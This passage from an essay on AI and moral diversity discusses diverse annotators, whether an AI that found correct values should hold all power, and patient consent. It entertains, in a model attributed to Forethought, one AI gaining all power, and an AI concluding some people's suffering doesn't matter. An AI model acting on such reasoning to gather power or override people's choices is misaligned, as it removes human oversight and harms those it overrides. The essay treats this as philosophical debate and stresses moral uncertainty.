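Not every disagreement deserves this attention. Fazelpour and Fleisher expect differences in background to matter little in routine tasks. Where experts have good reason to agree, presenting both sides equally would give outliers too much weight. It also isn't enough for developers to recruit more people from a mistreated group, because belonging to it doesn't guarantee that someone has thought about how others treat it.

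Discussion takes time and can cause friction, so Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest asking people for their reasons as well as their labels. A developer could then tell the fifth person's insight from a careless mistake. The proposal is plausible, but it rests on research about human groups, and they did not test it on an AI system. A very capable AI might eventually recognise the insult unaided, but it would still have to learn from somewhere what the word means to its targets.

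### If an AI could find the right values

The case against moral diversity is simplest if some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A better reasoner might then discover them alone, as a mathematician can prove a theorem without asking what others believe. Diversity would preserve mistakes as well as insights. For centuries many people defended slavery, and giving them a share of power for the sake of diversity would have kept others enslaved for longer. Groups with opposing values also fight wars that they might avoid if they shared the same values.

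Ethics has no equivalent of a program that checks proofs. If an AI concluded that some people's suffering didn't matter, nobody could easily tell whether it was right. Moral reasoning also depends on its starting assumptions, and an AI with the wrong ones may reason flawlessly to the wrong conclusion. But a large group of people could share the same wrong assumptions, as many societies did about slavery.

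If everyone knew for certain that an AI had found the correct values, the best choice under Forethought's first model would be to give that AI all the power. In that model, a single bodhisattva achieves 100% of the possible value, while a large mixed group achieves 50%. Champions of rare values would have nothing to add, and the AI would have no reason to be humble about its aims. These arguments for diversity therefore all depend on moral uncertainty. Schwitzgebel's case for caution would still partly apply, because an AI with perfect values could misjudge the consequences of its actions, especially if other superintelligent AIs were reacting to them.

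Other arguments assume only that people's interests count. An AI with the right values would still have to learn what hurts people and what they enjoy, and their choices and complaints would be evidence of both. If the right values include respect for people's decisions, the AI would also need a patient's permission before operating. Unlike Levy's argument that AIs would have reason to preserve people, these arguments don't depend on people being useful to AIs.

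Several of the arguments would apply equally well to a diverse group of AI systems. Forethought's first model requires only that powerholders have different values and that some of them have the right ones. AIs could meet that condition, although models with similar training might share moral mistakes as they share factual ones. AIs with different aims could also trade with one another, and Schwitzgebel's proposal already counts other AIs among those whose approval matters. But no number of AIs could consent to an operation for a patient who was awake and able to decide. An AI would have a similar right to decide its own affairs only if it had interests of its own.
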